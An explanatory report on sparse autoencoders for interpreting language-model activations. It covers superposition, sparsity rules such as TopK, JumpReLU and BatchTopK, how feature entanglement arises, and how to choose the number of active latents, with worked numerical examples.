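# Sparse autoencoder features: entanglement, the choice of sparsity, and transfer between models

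## What a sparse autoencoder does and how its features can stay mixed

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the list of numbers that the larger network holds at some point in its computation and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, such as French text or legal terminology, so that a person can look at the few in use and see what the network is representing. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a network computes its outputs by examining its parts.

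A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. This vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B. Interpreting an activation one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

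### Concepts as directions

Most work with sparse autoencoders assumes that the meaningful units are directions in the space of activations, which need not line up with single neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* that, under this assumption, each feature, meaning a concept that the network represents, has its own direction. The activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The familiar evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The assumption covers only how the network stores a feature, so detecting that a text is in French, for example, may still take a complicated computation.

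Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three and did not commit firmly to any. A single direction also can't represent every feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found days of the week and months of the year arranged on circles, and each circle takes a two-dimensional plane to represent.

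A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. A language model plausibly needs to represent far more concepts than that, and it can do so if the directions overlap slightly. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

The smallest useful picture has three features in two dimensions. Draw three arrows of length 1 from the centre of a flat sheet, at 120° to each other:

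- feature A points along (1, 0)
- feature B points along (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C points along (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose only A is present, at strength 1. The network reads each feature back by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's arrow. This gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The negative readings are interference, and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them. The network has stored three features in two dimensions and recovered the right one exactly. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are each 0.5, half the correct value. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this case from one where no features are present.

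So superposition is worthwhile when features are rare. Shi and colleagues calculate the error for an even smaller case, two features that share a single line and point in opposite directions. If each is present independently with probability *p*, the readout fails only when both are present, and the expected total error is 2*p*². If the line represents only one feature and the other is dropped, the expected error is *p*. At *p* = 1%, sharing the line reduces the error fifty-fold, from 0.01 to 0.0002. Sharing gives a lower error whenever *p* is below one half.

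Small networks, at least, do learn these arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important, placing them at right angles, and dropped the other three. With five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them in a regular pentagon.

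### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activations are sums of a few overlapping directions, then one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. A sparse autoencoder does this with two steps. Write *x* for the activation. The encoder computes

z = ReLU(E x + b)

where E is a matrix of learned weights and b a learned offset. The result z is a much longer list than *x*, with one number for each latent, and most of the numbers are zero. The decoder then builds a copy of the activation,

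x̂ = D z + c

where each column of the matrix D is one direction in the dictionary and c is another offset. The copy is therefore a sum of the directions of the latents that fired, each scaled by how strongly it fired. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The right-hand term is a penalty on the total strength of the *m* latents, and its weight λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy activations accurately using hundreds of latents at once, and the result would be no easier to read than the original neurons. Dictionary directions have to keep length 1. Otherwise, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders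 Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only a fixed number of the strongest latents.

In this numerical example, the dictionary consists of the three arrows A, B and C, and the encoder uses the same three directions. Both offsets are zero and λ is 0.1. The activation to copy is (2, 0.3).

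1. The encoder's three dot products are 2, −0.74 and −1.26.
2. The ReLU turns them into z = (2, 0, 0). Only the latent for A fires.
3. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0), so the copy is (2, 0).
4. The squared error is 0.3² = 0.09, the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the loss is 0.29.

Real dictionaries differ mainly in size. A typical one for a language model has tens of thousands of latents. In the training runs that Shi and colleagues list for Google's Gemma-2-2B, each dictionary was trained on activations from 500 million tokens.

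Many papers call the units of the autoencoder "features". *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls them latents, to distinguish them from the concepts that supposedly make up the language model's activations. The distinction is useful because, if "feature" refers only to those concepts, whether a given latent corresponds to a feature is an open question each time. Similarly, an autoencoder with 30 million latents is no evidence that the model has 30 million features.

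### From small models to whole model families

The problem of writing vectors as sparse sums of learned elements dates back to work on sparse coding in the 1990s. Researchers began applying this approach widely to language models in 2023. That year, Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and Anthropic published similar work on a small transformer. Cunningham and colleagues scored each latent by having a language model describe it from sample texts, then use the description to predict where else it would activate. The latents scored higher than single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, but their advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared by the last one.

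In 2024, OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and Anthropic trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet. Shi and colleagues report that only about 12 million of Anthropic's 34 million latents ever fired.

Laboratories now publish dictionaries for entire model families, so a researcher can often download one instead of training it. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million latents. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, in versions that let 50 or 100 latents fire per token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a set for Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Training these dictionaries takes a lot of computing power. The first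 Gemma Scope, in 2024, used more than a fifth as much as training GPT-3 did.

### The usual measures

Anyone who downloads or trains such a dictionary meets the same few numbers.

L0 is the average number of latents that fire per token, and reconstruction error is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. In the example above, L0 is 1 and the error is 0.09. Explained variance rescales the error so that 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation.

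An accurate copy by that standard can still damage the model, if the small part that went missing was important. Loss recovered tests for this. Researchers run the language model with the copy in place of the activation and measure how well it still predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the score as

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where each H is the model's prediction loss (lower is better): H_orig with the activation intact, H* with the copy, and H₀ with the activation set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0, the score is 7.6 / 8.0 = 0.95. Part of that high score comes from the baseline, since setting a whole layer's activation to zero wrecks most models. Explained variance and the effect on predictions can also move differently. When He and colleagues compared dictionaries with L0 of 80 and 160, explained variance hardly changed, but the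 model's predictions generally survived better at 160.

The remaining measures concern what a direction represents. Cosine similarity compares two directions using only the angle between them. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Arrows A and B have a cosine similarity of −0.5.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a known concept from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. A good score shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it. A bad score doesn't prove that the information is absent, because superposition can hide a feature from a linear readout. Shi and colleagues show that when two features lie on one line, the best linear readout captures only half the variance of each, however rare they are, while a readout with a ReLU comes close to recovering them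 perfectly.

k-sparse probing applies the same idea to a dictionary. For a concept such as positive sentiment, Karvonen and colleagues rank the latents by how much their average strength differs between texts with and without the concept, keep the top *k*, and train a linear probe on those alone. They report *k* = 1, 2 and 5 and concentrate on 1, where the question is simply whether a single latent picks out the concept.

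### Known answers, and what the loss leaves out

None of these numbers directly measures whether the latents match the model's features, because nobody has a list of a real language model's features to check against. Toy models avoid this problem because the researcher invents the features, decides how often each occurs and which occur together, and generates activations by adding up their directions. Elhage and colleagues used the simplest version, in which each feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder on such data can mark every latent right or wrong by its cosine similarity to the true directions.

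*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports a synthetic test with 128 true features, in which a feature counted as found if some latent matched it with a similarity of at least 0.9. An autoencoder with 20 active latents per input found 98.4% of the features, but one with 50 found 23.4%. Allowing more active latents normally makes the reconstruction more accurate, so reconstruction error would probably not have revealed the problem. This result may not carry over to language models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their own toy models to real networks.

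Such failures occur because training optimises for accurate, sparse copies, while people want it to recover the model's own features. Lamsiyah and colleagues call this recovery "a separate endpoint".

In the example of the three arrows, a dictionary can get a lower loss by representing the features incorrectly. Suppose A and B often occur together at strength 1, giving the activation (0.5, 0.87). A correct dictionary copies this perfectly with the A latent and the B latent both at strength 1, for a penalty of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A dictionary with an extra latent for "A and B together", pointing along (0.5, 0.87), also copies it perfectly, but with only that latent active at strength 1, so the penalty is 0.1. Training will tend towards this second dictionary if the pair is common enough to be worth a latent. In the extreme case Karvonen and colleagues describe, a dictionary of unlimited size could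 give every activation its own latent. It would reach perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1, but we would learn nothing about the model from it.

Cunningham and colleagues cite both experiments and theory in which a loss of this form still recovers the true directions. But recovery depends heavily on the conditions, and in one later analysis that Shi and colleagues review, it occurred only within a narrow range of sparsity.

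In this report, entanglement means any failure of latents to match features one to one. It takes three main forms. In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a general one as the dictionary grows. For example, a single latent for apostrophes is replaced by one for "we'll" and another for "don't". In feature absorption, a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, the latent for words beginning with S doesn't fire on "short", because a latent for "short" already encodes that the word begins with S. In feature hedging, a single latent combines features that tend to occur together, because the dictionary has too few latents or allows too few to fire.

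## Choosing how sparsity is enforced

The loss in the worked example keeps most latents silent by penalising their total strength. Several other rules do the same job. They differ in how accurately they report a feature's strength, how freely the number of active latents can vary from token to token, and which concepts a single latent can pick out. Most of them start from the same encoder output, a list v with one reading per latent:

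v = E x + b

The rule then turns the readings v into the strengths z that the decoder uses.

### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The L1 penalty, named after the mathematical term for a sum of absolute values, is the rule from the worked example:

z = ReLU(v), with λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ) added to the loss

The user sets λ. The goal is to limit the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps, so training can't reduce it gradually. Training instead penalizes the latents' total strength, which changes smoothly. It can lower this total by silencing latents, as intended, but also by weakening the ones that remain active, which is called shrinkage.

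Shrinkage follows directly from the loss. Take one latent whose direction has length 1, and an activation lying along that direction, so that a single number x describes it. If the latent fires at strength a, the loss is

(x − a)² + λa

Its slope with respect to a is −2(x − a) + λ. Setting the slope to zero gives

a = x − λ/2

With λ = 0.2, a feature with a true strength of 1 makes the latent fire at 0.9. A feature with a true strength of 0.2 comes out at 0.1, half the correct value, and anything weaker than 0.1 comes out at 0, because strengths can't be negative.

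Adding 0.1 back afterwards wouldn't repair this in general, because the size of the distortion depends on which other features are present. In the example of the three arrows, suppose A and B are both present at strength 1. The strengths that minimise the loss at λ = 0.2 are then 0.8 each, because the two arrows partly cancel and weakening both adds less error. Choosing the active latents better doesn't help either. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that shrinking the strengths can lower the loss even when exactly the right latents are active.

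The penalty can also produce dead latents, which never fire. A ReLU has zero slope for negative readings, so a latent that is always silent gets no gradient and may stay that way for the rest of training. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that the L1 penalty makes this more likely by continually pushing readings down. They also object that λ is awkward to set, because the user finds out only after training how many latents fire, and the balance between the penalty and accuracy shifts during training. Their comparison used values of λ from 0.001 to 0.1.

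### Separating the decision to fire from the strength

Gated sparse autoencoders address shrinkage by giving each latent two readings. One reading, g, decides whether the latent fires, and the other, m, sets its strength:

z = ReLU(m) if g > 0, otherwise 0

The sparsity penalty applies to g, so it no longer reduces the strength. The user still sets λ and finds out how many latents are active only after training.

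JumpReLU makes the same separation with a single reading and a threshold θ, which training adjusts separately for each latent:

z = v if v > θ, otherwise 0

Unlike a lower bias, a threshold can remove interference without weakening correct activations. Suppose a latent's activation is 1 when its feature is present and 0.15 when it is caused only by interference. Lowering the bias by 0.3 sets the interference to zero, but it also reduces the correct activation to 0.7. A threshold of 0.3 sets the interference to zero and leaves the correct activation at 1.

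The threshold θ is hard to train because training works by following slopes. Moving θ slightly usually leaves the output unchanged, but the output jumps when θ crosses a reading, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) handle this with straight-through estimators, which substitute an artificial slope during training but keep the jump in the actual computation. These estimators also let them penalise the number of active latents directly, instead of using total strength as a substitute. On activations from Gemma 2 9B, their dictionaries reconstructed more accurately at a given sparsity than gated and TopK dictionaries did.

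JumpReLU's gradient is approximate because it uses an artificial slope, which applies only near the threshold. The user has to choose the width of that zone in addition to the weight of the penalty. The change of penalty may matter more than the jump itself. When Chen and colleagues trained dictionaries with an ordinary L1 penalty, ReLU and JumpReLU had nearly identical trade-offs between error and sparsity.

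### A fixed number of active latents

TopK has no penalty at all. It keeps the k largest readings for each token, sets the others to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone:

z = ReLU(v) for the k largest readings, otherwise 0

In a TopK autoencoder, the user sets k, the number of latents active on each token, so L0 is k. The loss has no penalty on activation strength, so the shrinkage derived above doesn't occur. But k is the same for every token, whether it is a comma or a word that involves many concepts. Latents can still die, because one that never reaches the top k receives no gradient from the reconstruction loss.

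BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest readings across a batch of B tokens, so each token keeps k on average, but the number can vary between tokens. The made-up example below uses k = 2, a batch of two tokens and a dictionary of four latents. The "ReLU" row uses biases lowered by 0.5, and the JumpReLU threshold is 0.5.

| Rule | Simple token | Complex token |
|---|---|---|
| Readings before any rule | 2.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 |
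| ReLU | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0, 0.7, 0.4, 0 |
| JumpReLU | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0 |
| TopK | 2.0, 0.2, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0 |

TopK keeps an activation of 0.2 on the simple token to fill its spare slot, though that activation may be only interference, and drops an activation of 0.9 on the complex token. In this example, BatchTopK drops the 0.2 and keeps the 0.9.

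With BatchTopK, whether a latent fires on one token depends on the rest of the batch, which makes the rule unsuitable for analysing a single sentence. After training, users therefore replace it with one fixed threshold, chosen so that k latents fire on average. The dictionary then works as a JumpReLU dictionary with a shared threshold. The switch seems harmless. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) tested it on dictionaries with 64 active latents in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*. Explained variance rose by 0.0013 for BatchTopK and fell from 0.858 to 0.851 for an ordinary TopK dictionary, which had never trained with a varying budget.

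Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK reconstructs better than TopK, but that comparing BatchTopK with JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2B gave mixed results for the model's next-token predictions. Their survey also covers AdaptiveK, which sets the number of active latents based on an estimate of the input's complexity.

### What a single latent can pick out

The choice of rule also affects which concepts a latent can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines the region of activation space in which a latent fires. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, a latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, so this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The latent can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else.

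Concepts that depend on magnitude break this condition. Suppose a network stores three concepts along the same direction, at strengths 1, 2 and 3. A latent with a threshold of 1.5 fires on the second and third, and a latent pointing the opposite way can fire on only the first two. No flat boundary separates strength 2 from both 1 and 3, so no single ReLU or JumpReLU latent can fire only on the middle concept. A person could infer that concept by comparing the two latents, but would have to know to look for it. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier work that found features of roughly this sort, known as onion features.

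TopK behaves differently because its latents compete. A latent fires only where its reading is among the k largest, and that region consists of wedges spreading out from a point. This suits concepts that differ in angle, including some that no flat boundary can separate. But a fixed k works well only if every concept needs the same number of directions. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier research that found truth along one direction, whereas the circle of weekdays needs two. With k = 1, the single active latent can't reproduce every position on the circle. With k = 2, two active latents can, but an activation that contains only the truth feature needs just one, and training will use the other for anything that reduces the error. ReLU and JumpReLU avoid this problem because they can use a different number of latents for each concept.

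Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on toy data, on real activations in a partly artificial setting and on natural datasets. They report that the existing rules missed concepts with the awkward shapes, and that SpaDE, an autoencoder they designed to allow for both, recovered them. The result weakens any inference from a missing latent, because a concept with no latent in a JumpReLU dictionary might have one in a TopK dictionary trained on the same activations. They acknowledge that it doesn't show which rule suits a given language model, because nobody knows how most of the model's concepts are arranged.

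### Training one dictionary for many budgets

TopK and BatchTopK users have to choose k before training, and lowering it later works badly. Balagansky and colleagues trained dictionaries at k = 128 and then ran them with smaller values of k. As k fell, many latents became almost dead, firing on fewer than one token in 100,000. These latents had made small but useful contributions to the reconstruction at k = 128, but they were rarely among the 32 strongest.

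HierarchicalTopK, their alternative, changes the loss so that every smaller budget counts as well. Write x̂ⱼ for the copy made from only the j strongest latents. The loss is then the average error over all budgets up to a maximum K:

loss = (1/K) × (‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_K‖²)

With a budget of 2, the earlier activation (2, 0.3) can be reconstructed exactly by a dictionary with its two directions along the axes or by one with them along the diagonals, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The ordinary TopK loss is zero for both, so it doesn't favour either. With only the strongest latent, the axis dictionary has an error of 0.09 and the diagonal one an error of 1.45. The hierarchical losses are 0.045 and 0.72, so training with the hierarchical loss favours the axis dictionary, whose strongest latent reconstructs more of the activation on its own.

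Balagansky and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents in this way on the output of Gemma-2-2B's twelfth layer, using a billion tokens and a maximum budget of 128. They compared it with separate TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries trained at budgets of 32, 64 and 128, and with JumpReLU dictionaries at several sparsity levels. The single dictionary matched or exceeded all of them in explained variance across this range and kept far more latents in use at small budgets.

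Its automated interpretability score, which measures how well a written description of a latent identifies the texts on which it fires, was also almost the same at 128 active latents as at 32. For TopK and BatchTopK, the score was lower at 128 than at 32. This suggests that a large budget needn't make latents harder to describe, although the evidence comes from one model, one text collection and an automated judge.

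Each training step took about 1% longer than an equally optimised TopK step, and including only every eighth budget in the loss gave indistinguishable results. The advantage ends at the maximum budget. BatchTopK continued to improve between 128 and 512 active latents, apparently because its training had included tokens with large budgets.

### Setting how often each latent fires

The TopK rules control how many latents fire on a token. Group Bias Adaptation controls how often each latent fires across tokens. In the published version of their paper, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, start from an experiment on synthetic data. They held latents to a chosen firing frequency p and checked how many of the true features some latent had learned. If a feature occurred with frequency f, latents learned it reliably when p lay in a band around f. Their theory puts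 the band, ignoring logarithmic factors, between

f and the smaller of √f and d × f

where d is the number of dimensions. When the features greatly outnumber the dimensions, the band is narrow, and Chen and colleagues expect real language models to be in this situation.

Since nobody knows the features' frequencies in advance, the method covers a range of them:

1. Divide the latents into ten groups with target frequencies spaced evenly on a ratio scale, from 10% down to 0.01%.
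2. Train the directions on reconstruction error alone, leaving the biases out of the gradient updates.
3. Every 50 steps or so, count how often each latent has fired. If it fires more often than its target, lower its bias by 1% of its largest recent reading.
4. If it has fired on fewer than about one input in a million, raise its bias by 1% of the average largest reading in its group.

The target is thus a ceiling, with a separate rescue for dead latents. Chen and colleagues report that 99% of latents stayed alive.

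The synthetic test mentioned earlier, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% at k = 20 to 23.4% at k = 50, comes from their work. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the 128 features shared 42 dimensions, half of the inputs contained three features and the other half 20, and the autoencoder had 8,192 latents. TopK's recovery had already fallen to 24.2% at k = 30. Group Bias Adaptation recovered all 128 features when its target frequencies ran from 0.001 to 0.5, but only five (3.9%) when they ran from 0.001 to 0.01.

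The theory explains that collapse. Each feature occurred in about 9% of inputs, so the formula gives a band from roughly 0.09 to 0.3. The wide range of targets includes this band, while the narrow range holds every latent to a frequency far below it.

More surprisingly, TopK with k = 20 recovered nearly all the features, even though inputs containing three features had 17 more active latents than they needed. Recovery collapsed only when k exceeded the number of features in the inputs that had the most. So the usual complaint that TopK wastes latents on simple tokens doesn't by itself explain the failure; the size of k mattered more. In a test in the 2025 version of the paper, where every input had three features, TopK matched the near-complete recovery of Group Bias Adaptation.

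Both methods can therefore fail badly when the user guesses wrong. Group Bias Adaptation makes this easier to avoid, because the user can set a wide range of targets. But all the features in the synthetic test were equally common, so it is weak evidence about language, where some concepts are thousands of times rarer than others. The method also provably recovers the features when the data come from a particular statistical model. A companion result, on whether the data determine the features at all, requires that any two features rarely occur together. The guarantee is therefore weakest for features that often occur together, which are the ones most at risk of hedging.

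On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about 66,000 latents, Chen and colleagues found that their method reconstructed about as well as TopK at the same share of active latents, and better than L1. Setting the highest target to 5% gave a larger error, and they recommend 10% to 50%.

### What speaks for each rule

The L1 penalty is the simplest to train, with exact gradients wherever a latent is active. It is still a reasonable choice when the directions of features matter more than their strengths, and Chen and colleagues found that its latents recurred across seeds more often than TopK's did. It is poorly suited to measuring how strongly a feature is present, because it shrinks activations. Gated autoencoders and JumpReLU both fix this, but JumpReLU needs only one pre-activation per latent, and it reconstructed better in the comparison by Rajamanoharan and colleagues.

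JumpReLU is a good choice when the number of active features probably varies a lot between tokens and the user can train several times to find the right penalty. TopK avoids that search because the user sets L0 exactly, which also makes it convenient for comparing dictionaries at equal sparsity. BatchTopK still lets the user set the average L0 but allows the number of active features to vary between tokens, so it looks like a better default than plain TopK for most new dictionaries.

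HierarchicalTopK is a good option when several people will use the same dictionary with different values of k, or when nobody has chosen k yet. Group Bias Adaptation is worth trying when dead latents are the main problem, or when the concepts of interest range from very common to very rare. However, most of the evidence for it so far comes from its inventors.

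## Setting how many latents may fire

Whichever rule enforces sparsity, the user still has to choose L0. Most papers treat this as a free choice and plot reconstruction error for the same design trained at several values of L0. The error falls as L0 rises, so a user who wants short descriptions picks a lower L0, and one who wants accurate reconstructions picks a higher one. Papers also use these curves to compare designs, and treat the design with the lower curve as better.

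Cunningham and colleagues looked for a knee in the curve, which would mark one point as special. If each activation were made of a limited number of features, one might expect the error to drop steeply until enough latents could fire and then level off. They consistently found a smooth trade-off instead. They took this as some evidence that activations have no single correct decomposition, though they thought confirming this would take many more experiments.

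Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a right value and that a dictionary trained far from it learns the wrong directions. If so, the curve is also a poor way to compare designs.

### Too few active latents

They begin with toy models, in which they know the true L0, the average number of features present per input. The smallest has five features at right angles to each other in 20 dimensions. Each is present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, here called the hub, tends to occur with each of the other four (a correlation of 0.4), and those four are otherwise unrelated.

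With L0 set to 2, a BatchTopK dictionary learned all five directions perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then set L0 to 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of latents that fire per input. They started this run from the correct dictionary to rule out poor initialization as the cause of a bad result. Training still moved the dictionary away from the correct directions. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the hub's direction, but none of each other's.

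When the hub was instead negatively correlated with the other features (−0.4), the same four latents included the hub's direction with a minus sign. In a language model, the latent for French poetry might then contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely occur together. Language has many such pairs of concepts, so the problem could be widespread.

The mixing increased as the correlation grew stronger and as L0 fell further below the correct value. Below an L0 of about 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

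A larger model has 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. A dictionary trained at an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. When the dictionary was trained at an L0 of 5, every latent contained parts of other features, and the latents for common features were affected most. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built the correct dictionary by hand and ran it at the same L0 of 5. On 100,000 inputs, the dictionary trained at 5 had an average squared error of 2.73, and the correct one had 4.88.

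The correct dictionary had higher error than the trained one at every L0 below the true L0. So a training method that always found the correct features would look worse than existing methods on a plot of error against L0, at least below the true L0. The result also weakens the argument from the missing knee, because training below the true L0 lowers the error by mixing features, which would tend to smooth out any bend in the curve.

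### Why the loss rewards mixing

An example with two features shows the cause. Suppose feature A points along (1, 0) and feature B along (0, 1), each has strength 1 when present, and only one latent may fire per input. The correct dictionary has one latent along each axis. In a tilted dictionary, the latent for B is the same, but the latent for A points slightly towards B, along (0.96, 0.28).

| Features present | Share of inputs | Error, correct dictionary | Error, tilted dictionary |
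|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 20% | 0 | 0.08 |
| B alone | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 40% | 1 | 0.46 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The correct dictionary has to drop one feature completely whenever A and B are both present. The tilted one recovers part of the dropped feature but adds a small error when A is alone. For a small tilt *t*, the error falls by about 2*t* when both are present and rises by about *t*² when A is alone. At *t* = 0.01, these changes are 0.02 and 0.0001. However rarely A and B occur together, a small enough tilt reduces the average error.

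Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for any number of orthogonal features, in a TopK autoencoder that has no offsets and uses the same directions for its encoder and decoder. If some inputs contain more features than the number of latents allowed to fire, tilting one latent slightly towards a feature that is sometimes left out always lowers the average error. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum of the loss, and training that starts there will move away from it.

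The theorem doesn't quite match the experiments. In the simplified autoencoder, any two features that sometimes occur together should mix with a plus sign. In the five-feature model, uncorrelated features didn't mix, and negatively correlated features mixed with a minus sign. The offsets, which the theorem leaves out, could explain the difference.

Suppose feature B never gets a slot and is present in 30% of the inputs without A. The decoder's offset can then supply 0.3 of B on every input. If B is present in 60% of the inputs with A, the best correction is for A's latent to add another 0.3 of B. If B is present in 10% of them, the best correction is to subtract 0.2, and at 30% no correction is needed. On this account, the offset covers the average, and latents mix features only to the extent that the features are correlated.

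Mixing is also hard to undo. In one run of the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso steadily lowered L0 from 20 to 11 over the first 25,000 steps and held it there for the last 5,000. The dictionary ended up with the correct features. In another run, they raised L0 from 2 to 11 on the same schedule, and many latents were still wrong at the end. They suggest that the mixed directions are a local minimum that training can't easily escape.

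HierarchicalTopK may have this problem, because most of the budgets in its loss are probably below the true L0 of a language model. By the argument above, the loss terms for those budgets should reward latents that mix features. The tests by Balagansky and colleagues might not have revealed any mixing, because none of them compared the latents' directions with true features.

### Too many active latents

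A dictionary with too many active latents fails for a different reason, which is that the loss can be as low for some incorrect directions as for the correct ones. Suppose every input contains either A or B but never both, so the true L0 is 1, and suppose two latents may fire. The correct dictionary and a skewed one with directions (0.96, −0.28) and (−0.28, 0.96) both reconstruct every input perfectly, so the reconstruction loss doesn't favour the correct one. The skewed dictionary reconstructs A by firing its two latents at strengths 1.14 and 0.33, and B by swapping those strengths. If only one latent could fire, the correct dictionary would still have no error, but the skewed one would have an error of 0.08.

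Each skewed latent contains a negative component of the other feature and fires on every input, when it should fire on only some.

In the 50-feature model, a dictionary trained at an L0 of 18 contained mixtures of this general kind, but many of its latents were still correct, whereas a dictionary trained at an L0 of 5 had no correct latents. This asymmetry makes sense because too low an L0 pushes training away from the correct directions, while too high an L0 only removes the pressure that keeps it there. It also fits the finding that a dictionary can recover when L0 starts too high.

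The true L0 is an average, which suits BatchTopK. For plain TopK, the theorem applies as long as some inputs contain more than k features, so the best k may be well above the average. This fits the synthetic test by Chen and colleagues, where TopK did well at k = 20 although inputs contained 11.5 features on average.

### Measuring overlap between the directions

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect sign of it. If many latents have taken in part of the same feature, their directions will have something in common. Their measure, c_dec, is the average overlap between pairs of decoder directions:

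c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents i and j

Take three features at right angles. A correct dictionary has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), every pair has a cosine similarity of 0, and c_dec is 0. Now suppose the second and third latents have each taken in some of the first feature:

- d₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- d₂ = (0.28, 0.96, 0)
- d₃ = (0.28, 0, 0.96)

The cosine similarities are 0.28 for d₁ and d₂, 0.28 for d₁ and d₃, and 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.08 for d₂ and d₃. Their average, c_dec, is 0.21. c_dec uses absolute values because mixing can be negative. If d₃ were (−0.28, 0, 0.96), the three similarities would be 0.28, −0.28 and −0.08. Their plain average would be close to zero, but c_dec would still be 0.21.

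A correct dictionary can have a high c_dec. The three arrows at 120° from the beginning of the report are a correct dictionary for their features, but their c_dec is 0.5 because three features in two dimensions have to overlap. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing dictionaries of the same width, trained on the same activations at different values of L0.

In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and at roughly the same L0 when the 50 features shared 40 dimensions. JumpReLU dictionaries gave a similar curve, and a wide range of penalties produced an L0 close to 11. This suggests that JumpReLU, trained with the Anthropic recipe that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used, can find about the right L0 by itself when the features are this simple.

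The best L0 also depends on the dictionary's width, and a narrower dictionary should generally have a lower L0. When the dictionary had 25 latents for the 50 features, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were present in an input on average. Some mixing remained at that L0 because having too few latents also causes mixing.

### Results on Gemma and Llama

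Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents at many values of L0 on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. They used 500 million tokens for each dictionary and three seeds for each value of L0, then scored every dictionary by k-sparse probing on more than 100 tasks.

The curve for Llama looked much like the one from the toy model, with a clear minimum. For Gemma, c_dec was nearly flat over a long range of L0, and its lowest point was somewhere in that range. Both curves had an elbow at an L0 of about 200, and c_dec rose steeply as L0 fell below that. Probing scores peaked at about the same L0.

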